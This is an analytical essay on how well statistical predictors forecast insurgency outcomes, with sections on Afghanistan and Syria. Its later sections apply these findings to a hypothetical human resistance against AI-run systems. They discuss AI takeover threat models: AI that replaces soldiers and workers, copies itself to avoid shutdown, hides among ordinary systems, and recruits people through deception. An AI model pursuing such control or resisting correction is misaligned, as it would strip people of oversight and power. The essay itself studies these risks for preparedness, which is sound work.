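The nineteenth-century cases are a less useful guide to the present. Anisin found no nonviolent campaigns in that century and many violent ones, most of which succeeded. Onken and colleagues point out that rebels could then get rifles much like the army's, whereas governments now have aircraft, tanks and guided missiles. The success rate must also depend heavily on the choice of cases, since incumbents won most of that century's insurgencies in Lyall and Wilson's data.

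### Do movements choose the method that suits them?

Dahl and others (2021), cited by Onken and colleagues, argue that movements choose their methods partly by their prospects. A movement with broad support can hold mass protests, while one with a few hundred followers may see armed struggle as its only option. If movements do choose this way, some of the higher success rate of nonviolent campaigns may come from their popularity, and an unpopular group wouldn't double its chances by giving up its weapons.

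In slides for the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2016), Chenoweth and Stephan say their project doesn't try to explain why some campaigns are violent and others aren't, or to find a formula for success. They control for features of the government and the conflict, but those can't fully account for how popular a movement could have become.

Movements that changed methods offer a better comparison because their cause and their people stay largely the same. The Timorese resistance had wide support during its armed phase and still lost. It later turned to nonviolence, but it also changed its leadership, dropped its Marxist ideology and won over the Catholic Church, so this case doesn't isolate the effect of nonviolence.

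A government's response can also change a movement's methods. Syria's uprising began in 2011 as a nonviolent movement and became a civil war after the government used military force against it. Researchers who treat the whole conflict as one violent campaign would count its failure against armed struggle, even though that failure began with the defeat of peaceful protest.

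## How far can the findings be trusted to predict new wars?

The predictors of insurgency outcomes give a reasonable starting estimate for a war already under way. They are much less useful for judging whether a new revolt would succeed, and almost useless for predicting when a government will fall. Forecasts about Afghanistan and the sudden end of the Syrian war show both the value and the limits of this evidence. Syria is also one of many wars whose effect on the statistics depends on how researchers classify it.

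### What counts as a win?

RAND's set includes 89 insurgencies. 73 of them had finished, including 19 that ended in compromise. Governments' win rate depends on how researchers count those compromises. The table gives the rate for all 73 wars and for three groups within them.

| How compromises count | All finished wars | Insurgents kept a state sponsor | Insurgents lost their sponsor | Insurgents never had one |
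|---|---|---|---|---|
| As government losses | 38% | 11% | 47% | 59% |
| As half wins | 51% | 20% | 68% | 71% |
| Left out | 52% | 14% | 80% | 77% |

Governments did badly against insurgents with steady support from a state, however compromises were counted. Insurgents who lost a sponsor did slightly worse than those who never had one if compromises are left out, but better if compromises count as government losses. Both categories contain so few insurgencies that chance could explain either result.

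RAND later studied 30 of the 89 insurgencies and counted each compromise as a win for whichever side it favored. By that count, governments won only 8 of the 30 (27 percent), including El Salvador, where the war ended in a negotiated settlement.

Colonial wars are harder to classify as wins or losses, because an army could defeat a revolt and the colony could still become independent soon afterward. British forces suppressed Kenya's Mau Mau revolt in the 1950s, and Britain left in 1963. RAND identifies seven African wars against colonial or white-minority rule and counts one, evidently Kenya, as a government victory.

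Kenya counts as a government win if the question is whether an army can suppress a revolt, but not if the question is whether a ruling power can keep its territory. Even then, it isn't clear that the insurgents caused Britain to leave, since Britain gave up most of its African colonies in the same years, including many without an insurgency. Britain also left Malaya in 1957, in the middle of a war that RAND treats as the classic counterinsurgency success, and the insurgents there didn't get the communist state they wanted.

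Counting Kenya as an insurgent victory would lower governments' share of decided wars only from 52 to 50 percent. The choice matters more within a region. Governments won 28 percent of decided wars in sub-Saharan Africa, but 36 percent without those seven wars. *Paths to Victory* went further and set some colonial wars aside.

### How much do the lists of wars differ?

Lyall and Wilson report how much of each earlier list their own data include:

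| Earlier list | Share of its wars in Lyall and Wilson's data |
|---|---|
| Uppsala Conflict Data Program | 76% |
| Fearon and Laitin | 76% |
| Political Instability Task Force, a research program funded by the US government | 48% |
| Correlates of War (civil wars) | 45% |

Nearly half of Lyall and Wilson's own wars appear in none of the four other datasets. Much of the mismatch is deliberate, since Lyall and Wilson leave out civil wars without a guerrilla campaign and add colonial wars that lists of civil wars omit. Still, two studies of "insurgency" or "civil war" may be describing largely different events. This probably explains much of the high win rate for incumbents that Balcells and Kalyvas found.

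The choice of wars also affects findings about duration. RAND dropped 51 of the 127 wars on Fearon and Laitin's list because it considered them unhelpful for studying how insurgencies end. Many were closer to coups or brief uprisings. Nearly half of the 51 ended in under two years, and all but nine ended within six years. Including them would lower the median length below the ten years that RAND reports, and about six in ten wars would then have lasted ten years or less.

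Researchers must even decide who the government was. In Yemen, Bosnia, Sierra Leone and Liberia, RAND's analysts decided mostly by who controlled the capital. They divided about 25 years of fighting in Afghanistan into four insurgencies, and the Taliban were the insurgents in two and the government in another.

### Revolts that never become wars

Lists of wars leave out the revolts that states stopped early. This selection effect can hide the influence of state strength on who wins.

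Suppose a strong state and a weak state each face 100 revolts, 80 poorly organized and 20 well organized. The strong state stops all 80 of the poorly organized revolts early, along with 10 of the well-organized ones. The weak state stops only 20 early, all of them poorly organized.

| | Strong state | Weak state |
|---|---|---|
| Revolts stopped early | 90 | 20 |
| Wars against poorly organized rebels | none | won 35 of 60 |
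| Wars against well-organized rebels | won 5 of 10 | won 5 of 20 |
| Win rate in the wars on the list | 50% | 50% |
| Revolts defeated in total | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

A researcher with a list of these wars would wrongly conclude that state strength makes no difference. The strong state is twice as likely as the weak one to win a war against well-organized rebels, and it defeats nearly every revolt it faces. A regression could detect the advantage in war if it included a good measure of how well organized the rebels were, but such measures are rare.

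The 50 percent figure is a fair forecast for a war that has already begun against either state. It is too high for a revolt that is only starting, because the rebels' chance would then be 5 percent against the strong state and 40 percent against the weak one.

Most of the independence movements in RAND's data succeeded, but RAND acknowledges that the data leave out every movement that collapsed before it grew large enough to count. Omitting some nonviolent campaigns can distort comparisons in the same way, and so can sponsors' choosing to back insurgencies that were already likely to win.

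### Few wars, many possible explanations

RAND's analysts recorded several dozen conditions for each war, then ran a regression on 73 wars using the dozen or so variables that gave the best results. Even if none of 40 conditions had any effect, about two would pass the usual significance test by chance.

Two conditions were statistically significant in RAND's regression. The coefficient for state support is four times its standard error, which would almost never happen by chance, even in 40 attempts. The coefficient for the insurgents' use of terrorism is only 2.2 times its standard error. Testing so many conditions could easily produce a result like that even if terrorism made no difference.

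Conditions also change during a war, but a data set of this type usually has only one entry per war. In 2006, RAND's analysts rated the Taliban as only marginally competent. When they published the study four years later, they conceded that this was certainly no longer true. A forecaster would have needed the later rating, which was not available when a forecast would have been most useful.

Wars also influence each other, but most regressions treat them as independent. RAND traces six of its 89 insurgencies to the breakup of the Soviet Union and three to the breakup of Yugoslavia, and links five to Vietnam. Communist insurgents took power in South Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia in 1975. The wars in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau ended after Portuguese officers overthrew their government in 1974. These six wars make up nearly a quarter of RAND's 26 insurgent victories, but they are closer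 to two independent cases than six.

### Why significant findings can predict badly

A condition can have a clear statistical link to defeat without improving yes-or-no forecasts. In Lyall and Wilson's data for the period since 1945, incumbents that used many helicopters won 12 percent of their wars, while the rest won 40 percent. Because both rates are below half, the best yes-or-no forecast is always that the incumbent won't win, which would be right in 90 of the 135 wars. Knowing about the helicopters helps only in estimating the probability of a win.

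State sponsorship is a better predictor. Predicting an insurgent victory whenever the insurgents had a state sponsor at any point, and a government victory otherwise, gives the right outcome in 38 of RAND's 54 decided wars, or 70 percent, compared with 52 percent for always predicting a government victory. But this rule was drawn from the same wars it is tested on, and rules usually do worse on other wars.

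Political scientists have examined this problem most closely for the onset of war. In *The Perils of Policy by P-Value*, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) re-examined the models of Fearon and Laitin and of Collier and Hoeffler, and found that statistically significant conditions often added little to the models' ability to predict where civil wars would start. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) similarly found that several well-established variables contributed little to predicting international conflict, and that models based only on the past record of conflict generally predicted better than models based only on outside conditions.

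Work on how long wars last and how severe they become has also had limited success:

- Ciflikli (2018), in *Learning conflict duration*, used machine learning to predict the length of both civil wars and wars between states. Most of the useful predictors were the same for both, which suggests that they aren't specific to insurgency.
- *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) forecast the eventual length and severity of civil wars that were going on in Turkey, Ethiopia and Myanmar in 2008. The model set their length by what amounts to repeated coin tosses, with odds based on past wars. Its forecasts of severity covered a very wide range.
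- *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction* (2025) sorted conflicts into three types. Greater certainty about a conflict's type went with less certainty about its deaths, length and geographic spread.

None of these is a test of who wins.

### What did the forecasts say about Afghanistan?

RAND used its regression to forecast the outcomes of the 16 insurgencies in its data that were still unfinished in 2006, including the one in Afghanistan. It predicted 14 government victories, two compromises and no insurgent victories. The forecast for Afghanistan proved wrong when the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021.

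One wrong prediction doesn't discredit the method. Insurgents had won none of the 28 finished wars with scores in the range that RAND took to indicate a government victory, but it was a mistake to conclude that they never would. If insurgents win 5 percent of such wars, a run of 28 without an insurgent victory would still happen about a quarter of the time, and there would be about an even chance of at least one insurgent victory among 14 new wars.

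RAND also developed a scorecard from its study of 30 insurgencies. The score is the number of good practices by the government's side minus the number of bad ones. Good practices include avoiding excessive harm to civilians and providing basic services, while bad ones include collective punishment and looting. In those 30 wars, governments won whenever they scored 5 or more and lost whenever they scored 0 or less, with no scores in between.

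A panel of 11 experts filled in the scorecard for Afghanistan in early 2011. *Counterinsurgency Scorecard* (Paul, Clarke and colleagues, 2013) repeated the exercise two years later with a larger set of past wars and a slightly different list of bad practices.

| | Early 2011 | Early 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Good practices | 8 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Bad practices | 4.5 of 12 | 6 of 11 |
| Score | +3.5 | +2 |
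| Past wars used for comparison | 30 | 71 |
| Position among them | Between the losses and the wins | Level with the lowest-scoring wins |

Afghanistan's score fell, but it moved into the winning group because the larger set of cases included governments that had won with a score of only +2. It would be safer to conclude that nobody knew which score separated wins from losses than to call the change an overall improvement, as Paul and colleagues do.

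Other results from the same research pointed to defeat. The 2013 panel found that Afghanistan fell short on two of the conditions that every winning government in *Paths to Victory* had met: cutting the insurgents' tangible support and having committed, motivated forces. It also doubted that the Afghan government could keep up several of the good practices once foreign troops left. These warnings were more useful than the total score, though it is easy to pick out the right findings in hindsight.

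Lyall and Wilson's estimates, published in 2009, would also have given the incumbent in Afghanistan a low chance of winning. Suppose an incumbent fighting at home against insurgents without foreign help would have a 75 percent chance of winning, or odds of 3 to 1. Foreign occupation multiplies those odds by 0.27, and insurgent access to both foreign aid and sanctuary multiplies them by 0.20. Together they reduce the odds to about 0.16, or a 14 percent chance. The Taliban had sanctuary in Pakistan, and many observers believed that Pakistan's intelligence service was helping them. This is a good forecast of the result, but the Taliban did not win until 2021, 12 years after the estimates were published.

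### Why is the timing so hard to predict?

According to research that RAND cites, losing governments tend to collapse faster and faster, while losing insurgencies decline more and more slowly. As an insurgent victory starts to look likely, soldiers, officials and neutral civilians try to avoid being on the losing side, and each defection makes the next more attractive. In Afghanistan in 1992, the communist government fell soon after one general changed sides with his whole militia. In August 2021, the Taliban took their first provincial capital nine days before they entered Kabul.

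Conditions such as terrain, foreign sponsorship and the type of government change too slowly to show when such a collapse will start. RAND recommends watching defections and desertions instead, but these can mislead. In the year after the Tet offensive of 1968, the number of communist defectors to the South Vietnamese side rose from about 18,000 to more than 40,000. Many observers thought the war was going well, but American support for it was crumbling, and South Vietnam fell in 1975.

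### What would the predictors have said about Syria?

In November 2024, most of these findings would have suggested continued stalemate in Syria. The war had lasted more than 13 years, and long wars are more likely to end in a draw. The front lines had barely moved since 2020. President Bashar al-Assad's army was larger than any rebel force and had the support of Russian aircraft and Iranian-backed fighters.

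Some findings were more favorable to the rebels. The rebels held territory along the Turkish border, where Turkish troops helped deter a government attack. One organization, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, had come to dominate the rebel-held northwest, an advantage according to Krause's theory. Rebels have also won conventional civil wars far more often than irregular ones, and Syria's war had long been conventional, with front lines and heavy weapons.

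The rebels attacked on November 27. Many government soldiers abandoned their positions, and Damascus fell on December 8.

A cautious forecaster might have given the rebels a 3 percent chance of victory in any one year. That adds up to about a 35 percent chance over the 14 calendar years from 2011 to 2024, so their victory was not extraordinary. But a forecaster who had to answer yes or no each year would have said no every time and been wrong only in 2024.

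The main change in 2024 was that Assad's allies could no longer rescue him. Russia was fighting in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that had fought for him. The evidence on governments that depend on foreign sponsors would have helped forecasters predict Assad's fall only if they had first predicted the course of those two other wars.

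## Which predictors would still favor people against AI-run systems?

No data set includes a war against an AI-run system, meaning armed forces, police or infrastructure directed by AI whose decisions people can no longer overrule. A finding about past insurgencies therefore applies to such a war only if the cause behind the finding is also present. For example, foreign occupiers have lost more often than governments fighting at home. If they lose because they can give up and go home, the finding gives people little reason to expect success against an AI system that has nowhere else to go. It might still apply if occupiers lose because they know too little about the local population.

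Judged this way, several predictors would favor people as long as an AI-run system still needed human soldiers or workers, but hardly any would clearly favor them once it needed neither.

### What would the system still need from people?

Three situations cover most of the possibilities:

- In a human-staffed system, AI makes the decisions, but human soldiers, police, technicians and informants carry them out.
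- In a human-supplied system, machines do the fighting and policing, but people still run the mines, power stations and factories that keep the machines working.
- A self-sufficient system needs people for neither.

A real system might use machine police in cities and human soldiers elsewhere. It might also replace its human staff and then its human workers during a war, in which case a longer war would favor it.

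Self-sufficiency would be hard for an AI to achieve. In a 2025 report, RAND listed the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers as one of four things an AI would need to cause human extinction, according to The Sociable, a technology news site. The others were the goal of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, and the ability to persuade or deceive people. An AI whose only goal was to stay in power would also need to maintain itself, because it could defeat every human opponent and still fail when its power stations broke down.

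### How much do machine forces depend on people today?

Uncrewed forces still need people at almost every stage. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using ground robots and aerial drones in place of frontline soldiers. People planned the attack, controlled the machines from farther back and maintained them between missions. By 2025, Ukrainian units were also using ground robots to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, mostly with people operating them remotely.

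The industry behind a machine force needs people as well. An article in Understanding AI, a technology newsletter, pointed out that few if any robots could repair overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. Robots may already be able to do some of these jobs.

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) describes how this dependence could shrink. Developers have begun to train robots on text, images and other data together, much as they trained the AI models that handle language and pictures. Many practical problems remain, but Vermeer and colleagues think a generally capable robot is plausible in the near future. Millions of cars, drones and household robots are already in use, so an AI system that gained control of them wouldn't have to build a robot workforce from nothing. The paper leaves out robots that states build for war, so it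 doesn't show how soon an army could do without people.

Vermeer and colleagues also warn that people who can repair infrastructure may become scarce once robots do most of that work. This would hurt a resistance movement because the system would no longer depend on those workers, and because people who wanted to live outside it might not be able to run their own water and power.

### Do machines lack information, or no longer need informants?

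Lyall and Wilson's theory of information starvation suggests that a machine army would do very badly against insurgents. If soldiers in vehicles learn too little because they rarely deal with civilians, an army with no soldiers might learn even less. Civilians could withhold what they know about the insurgents, and the machines would continue to punish the wrong people.

The opposing view is that cameras, phone records and drones could find insurgents without anyone's help. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that AI will probably make surveillance more pervasive and more accurate. A state with advanced enough AI might then predict and stop unrest before it put pressure on the government. Kulveit and colleagues argue this but don't measure it.

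In the model that Berman and colleagues used for Iraq, a government's chance of control is the share of information it obtains multiplied by its ability to act on it. If that ability is 0.8 and civilians pass on half of what the government needs, its chance of control is 40 percent, which falls to zero if everyone stays silent. If sensors independently picked up 80 percent of the information, the government would have 90 percent of it with civilian help, and a 72 percent chance of control. If everyone then stayed silent, the chance would still be 64 percent, a drop of 8 points instead of 40.

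A surveillance system would have to be very accurate to pick insurgents out of a population. Suppose a million people include 1,000 insurgents, and the system flags 99 percent of the insurgents but also 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 990 insurgents and 9,990 innocent people, so more than nine in ten suspects would be innocent. If it wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, about nine in ten suspects would be insurgents. Collecting more data doesn't guarantee that improvement, especially if insurgents change their behavior to look like everyone else.

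Machine forces might also avoid the problem that Lyall and Wilson describe. Unlike tank crews, robots could be numerous enough to stay in every village, and an AI system could speak to each resident in their own language. It could also offer money or safety in exchange for information, and even people who hated it might accept. The system would still use informants, but it wouldn't need human soldiers to reach them.

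The available cases don't settle the dispute because they combine machines with people. American drones suppressed attacks in part of Pakistan, but with help from Pakistan's government and probably from informants. In Xinjiang, China has used cameras, phone checks and software that flags suspects, but it also hired large numbers of police and sent officials to stay in people's homes. It is unclear whether the technology still needed all those people or the government chose to use both.

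A better test would change one source of information while the other stayed the same. For example, researchers could study districts that keep their cameras and drones but lose their tip line for lack of money. If attacks and wrongful arrests then rise, informants still matter. If neither changes, sensors have probably replaced them. Researchers could also study districts where hardly anyone informs, before and after sensors arrive. Both studies would need to run for years and record who controls each district, since insurgents might respond to new sensors by lying low for a while.

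Until such evidence exists, the information problem favors people mainly against a human-staffed system, which relies on officers and informants who can stay silent. It could favor either side against machine forces.

### Would superior resources be enough?

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, made an early case that people would lose. He argues that AI systems wouldn't have to be smarter than people to defeat them. Using researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimates, he calculated that whoever trained the first AI able to do any job a person can do from a computer could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is over 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves. The copies could earn money to run more copies. In his view, the outcome depends on how the AIs' total number and resources compare with those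 of people.

Insurgents have repeatedly beaten opponents with far greater resources. They usually won because the stronger side tired of the war or because its soldiers and officials stopped obeying, and seldom by destroying its army. Both of the usual causes depend on the stronger side being made up of people, so these victories may not show that people could defeat AI-run systems.

Casualties put pressure on a human government because soldiers have families, and voters or the ruling elite may decide that the war isn't worth it. Robots have no families, and an AI-run system by definition doesn't have to obey voters. Losses would matter to it only if they exceeded production. If it lost 500 robots a month, it could fight indefinitely with factories that made 600, but would eventually run out if they made only 400. If the system depended on people for its supplies, workers would have some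 influence over whether production kept up with losses.

Mack and Arreguín-Toft think delay helps guerrillas by putting political pressure on the stronger side, but an AI system might face no such pressure. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI would be in no hurry once people had lost control, because they would probably never regain it. Delay could work against people if the system used the time to replace the workers it still needed.

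Mutiny has been the other great weakness of human incumbents. In a 2025 report, *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that anyone seizing power has needed others to cooperate, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep working. They argue that AI could replace those people, letting a small group or even one person take over a country without persuading many others. They are mainly concerned with people who use AI to seize power, but an AI system acting on its own would not need that cooperation either.

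*Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar argument about governments already in power. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, so it can't harm the groups those people come from too badly. Some members of those forces may also refuse particular orders. Automation would weaken both limits.

Loyalty shifts are therefore probably people's greatest advantage against a human-staffed system, but they would disappear from the security forces once machines replaced soldiers and police. Even in a human-staffed system, soldiers would have to find out that others were also willing to refuse orders, and an AI that read their messages could make that difficult. Machines might also disobey the system that directs them, but we have no reason to assume they would do so on people's behalf.

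This change might happen without any takeover. Kulveit and colleagues describe a government that automates its police, courts and offices because the machines do the work better. Crime falls, services improve and elections continue, but citizens lose the means to force the government to listen. People might not resist until it was too late, because no single event would prompt them to. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this kind of scenario and notes that it assumes uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, governments might need human police and officials for much longer.

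### Could workers do what soldiers no longer can?

If an AI-run system depends on people for supplies, workers can still strike even though there are no human soldiers to mutiny. Many nonviolent campaigns have succeeded without major defections from the security forces, so other groups' refusal to cooperate may sometimes be enough.

Kulveit and colleagues compare future AI-run states with countries funded by oil revenue, whose governments can be less responsive to citizens because they don't need their taxes. Iran was such a country in 1978, but its government still depended on the workers who produced the oil. Their strikes that autumn cut off much of its income, and the shah left in January 1979. The strikes don't show what would happen against a machine army, though, because the shah's human army also stopped defending his government.

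Whether workers could win concessions would depend on how badly the system needed them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses bargaining theory to examine the hope that people will keep their influence because AI depends on what they supply. In this theory, each side's share depends on what it would get if they failed to agree, called its disagreement point.

Suppose people and an AI system can produce 100 units of output together, and people get nothing if the two sides fail to agree. If the system could produce 40 alone, cooperation adds 60, and an even split of that gain gives people 30. If it could produce 95 alone, cooperation adds 5 and people get 2.5. People could be doing the same work in both cases, but the system would lose much less from a strike in the second.

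A strike is also a contest over who can hold out longer. If the system controls food, water and electricity, people may run short before its machines do. It may also need only a few skilled workers, whom it could reward or guard closely while neglecting everyone else. A system that depends on people for its supplies is therefore vulnerable to a strike only if the essential workers act together and can survive while they do.

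### What if the system doesn't care whether people survive?

Many theories of counterinsurgency assume that an incumbent needs something from civilians. In the model for Iraq, the government provides services because it wants information. Other incumbents want taxes, labor, votes or a reputation for decency. These needs give even a brutal government some reason for restraint, but a self-sufficient AI system might have none of them.

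An AI system could attack people without hating them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that a system with a fixed objective may rate any future in which people interrupt it as worse than one in which they don't. That objective could then lead it to resist them. A system with a different objective might favor cooperating with people who wanted to correct it.

Indifference would weaken one of the best reasons to expect repression to backfire. When a human government kills civilians, it may lose informants, taxpayers, foreign support and the loyalty of its own officials. A self-sufficient system could lose all of these without harm. Violence might still drive people to join the insurgents, but the evidence for this is mixed even for human wars. If Merom is right that strong armies lose mainly because they are unwilling to be brutal enough, indifference would give the system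 a large advantage.

It might also lead the system to leave many people alone. A system that needed only data centers, mines and power stations could defend those and ignore remote villages, much as some governments ignore weak rebels in areas they don't value. RAND's Michael Vermeer argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that wiping out humanity would be harder than many people think. But surviving this way wouldn't count as winning, because the villagers wouldn't have regained control of anything the system wanted.

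An AI-run system that depends on people for its supplies has more reason for restraint than one that doesn't, because it needs workers who are alive and able to work. This protects people only while their labor is worth more to the system than the trouble of keeping them.

### Could anyone sponsor or shelter the resistance?

Support from a foreign state is one of the strongest predictors of insurgent victory, but a sponsor needs a territory, an army and an economy that the incumbent doesn't control. If an AI-run system controlled the whole world, people might find refuge in places it couldn't reach, but there would be no friendly government to send them weapons or let them train across a border.

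Loss of control could be partial. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three degrees: deviation, bounded and strict. If an AI-run system held only some countries, their neighbors would have a strong reason to help the resistance, because they might be taken over next. This motive could make them steadier sponsors than states that back rebels to harass a rival.

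Neighboring countries would also have reasons to stay out of the war. Karnofsky thinks an AI might gain enough weapons and human allies that governments would hesitate to attack its territory, as they do today with many small countries. A country that sponsored the insurgents could be vulnerable if its own army and power grid ran on similar AI systems. It would have to defend those systems while supplying a war next door.

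Rivalry among AI systems could also help people by giving them somewhere else to go. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, that chooses between trading with them and stealing from them. In the model, the AI cooperates if people can credibly punish it. If they can't, competition between AIs that control different areas, which the paper calls a "market for theft", can still limit how much each one takes. An AI takes less when people can leave for a rival's area, because it would lose what they produce.

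This protection requires open borders, rival AIs and people who produce something worth having, so it would be weakest against a self-sufficient system. Karnofsky adds that a balance of power wouldn't help if the AIs shared goals and cooperated against people. A rival AI might also sponsor a resistance movement and then replace the system it helped overthrow.

### Terrain, government reach, money and unity

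Rough terrain helps insurgents survive because soldiers and police struggle to reach or see them. Aircraft and sensors already reduce that advantage, and machines that could work in remote places for long periods would reduce it further. Losing it might not change the outcome of a war much, since there is little evidence that terrain ever helped insurgents win.

Low state capacity matters for a similar reason. A human-staffed system might have the same trouble with corrupt or absent officials that weak governments have. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI administrators to apply policies more consistently and to have no independent power bases, which would remove much of that trouble. An AI-run system might still govern badly at first where it had few machines or poor connections.

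Poverty could help a resistance movement grow, if Collier and Hoeffler are right that it makes rebels cheap to recruit. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a scenario in which wages collapse and many people can't afford basic necessities. But the evidence links poverty to the start of wars, not to rebel victory, and a self-sufficient system could also give people enough to keep them from resisting.

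Contraband has mostly helped rebels keep fighting. Rebels need buyers and a way to get paid, so contraband would be much less useful if the system controlled ports and banks. If the system had only partial control, rebels could still sell to outsiders. In a fully automated economy, there might be no one to sell to and few weapons to buy.

It isn't clear that unity helps rebels win even against human governments. An AI system might make unity harder by offering different factions different deals. Karnofsky expects AIs to recruit people through threats, deception and honest promises of better treatment, and past rebels have often changed sides with less inducement than that. A common enemy might unite people, though perhaps only while the fighting lasted.

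Capturing the Shining Path's leader badly damaged the group, but this tactic may have no equivalent against AI-run systems. AI models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centers at once, and Vox notes that a rogue AI could copy itself across the servers it had access to, so shutting down one copy might achieve nothing.

### The predictors compared

The table gives a judgment about whether each predictor would favor people, based on the causes researchers have proposed rather than on estimates from data.

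| Predictor | What must hold for it to help people | Human-staffed | Human-supplied | Self-sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanization and information | The system can't identify insurgents without civilians' help | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Guerrilla strategy | Delay hurts the system more than the insurgents | Somewhat | Only if production suffers | Probably not |
| Sponsors and sanctuary | Some states remain outside the system's control | Yes, if control is partial | Yes, if control is partial | Less, even if control is partial |
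| Rough terrain | The system can't see or reach everywhere | For survival | For survival, but less | Doubtful |
| Low state capacity | The system leaves some districts poorly governed | Somewhat | Only early on | Probably not |
| Money from contraband | Insurgents can reach buyers and suppliers outside the system | For survival | If control is partial | Probably not |
| Cohesion | The movement can organize without the system dividing it | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
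| Resolve and casualties | Losses put pressure on whoever or whatever makes decisions | Somewhat | Only if losses exceed production | Probably not |
| Loyalty shifts | The system needs people who are able to refuse | Yes | Yes, among workers | No |

Several rows depend on the system needing people's work. If workers can stop production, delay and losses also do more damage to the system. People would therefore lose several advantages at about the same time if the system stopped needing their work. In the first two situations, adding up the rows would make people's position look more secure than it is.

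The first row is the least certain. If sensors can't replace informants, even a self-sufficient system might be unable to control a hostile population, though it could still destroy one. If sensors can replace them, people would lose their best remaining advantage against machine forces even while those forces still depended on human industry.

### Are people better placed before the system takes control?

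Before an AI controls a country, it would be the insurgent. Karnofsky compares the AIs in his scenario to people planning a revolution, who avoid isolated, doomed attacks and wait until they can act together with a real chance of success. The AIs would hide among AI systems doing ordinary work, and they would need human allies and a defended place to run their servers, which he calls an "AI headquarters". Insurgency researchers would call these external support and sanctuary.

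Human governments would then have an incumbent's advantages, including the chance to stop a revolt before it becomes a war, but also an incumbent's difficulty identifying the enemy. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises, each with 10 to 16 people playing senior American officials who faced a huge cyberattack. About a week later in the scenario, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motives were responsible. The agents controlled robots, drones and systems such as water and power supplies.

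Participants in the exercises wanted very different responses, some of them incompatible, depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once AI agents had spread so far. But Smith and colleagues had written that spread into the scenario, so the exercises don't show how likely it is or how well a real response would work. They are better evidence that officials would lose time working out whom they were fighting.

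Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that efforts to contain an AI may fail if it gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. They also found no agreement on which warning signs should trigger an emergency response.

The options become much more drastic after that. In a November 2025 paper, Vermeer examined three ways the United States might counter a rogue AI that had spread around the world, including shutting down the global Internet. He chose options that a powerful government could in theory carry out alone and at short notice. A resistance movement without a state behind it would have no comparable options.

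Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that very little research covers what to do once an AI is operating outside human control. He proposes preparing infrastructure and institutions in advance and planning how to contain the AI. Participants in the RAND exercises also wanted secure communications and backup systems for essential services. If those systems worked without the AI, they could give people some of the benefits insurgents have gotten from a sanctuary, but people would have to build them before they lost control.
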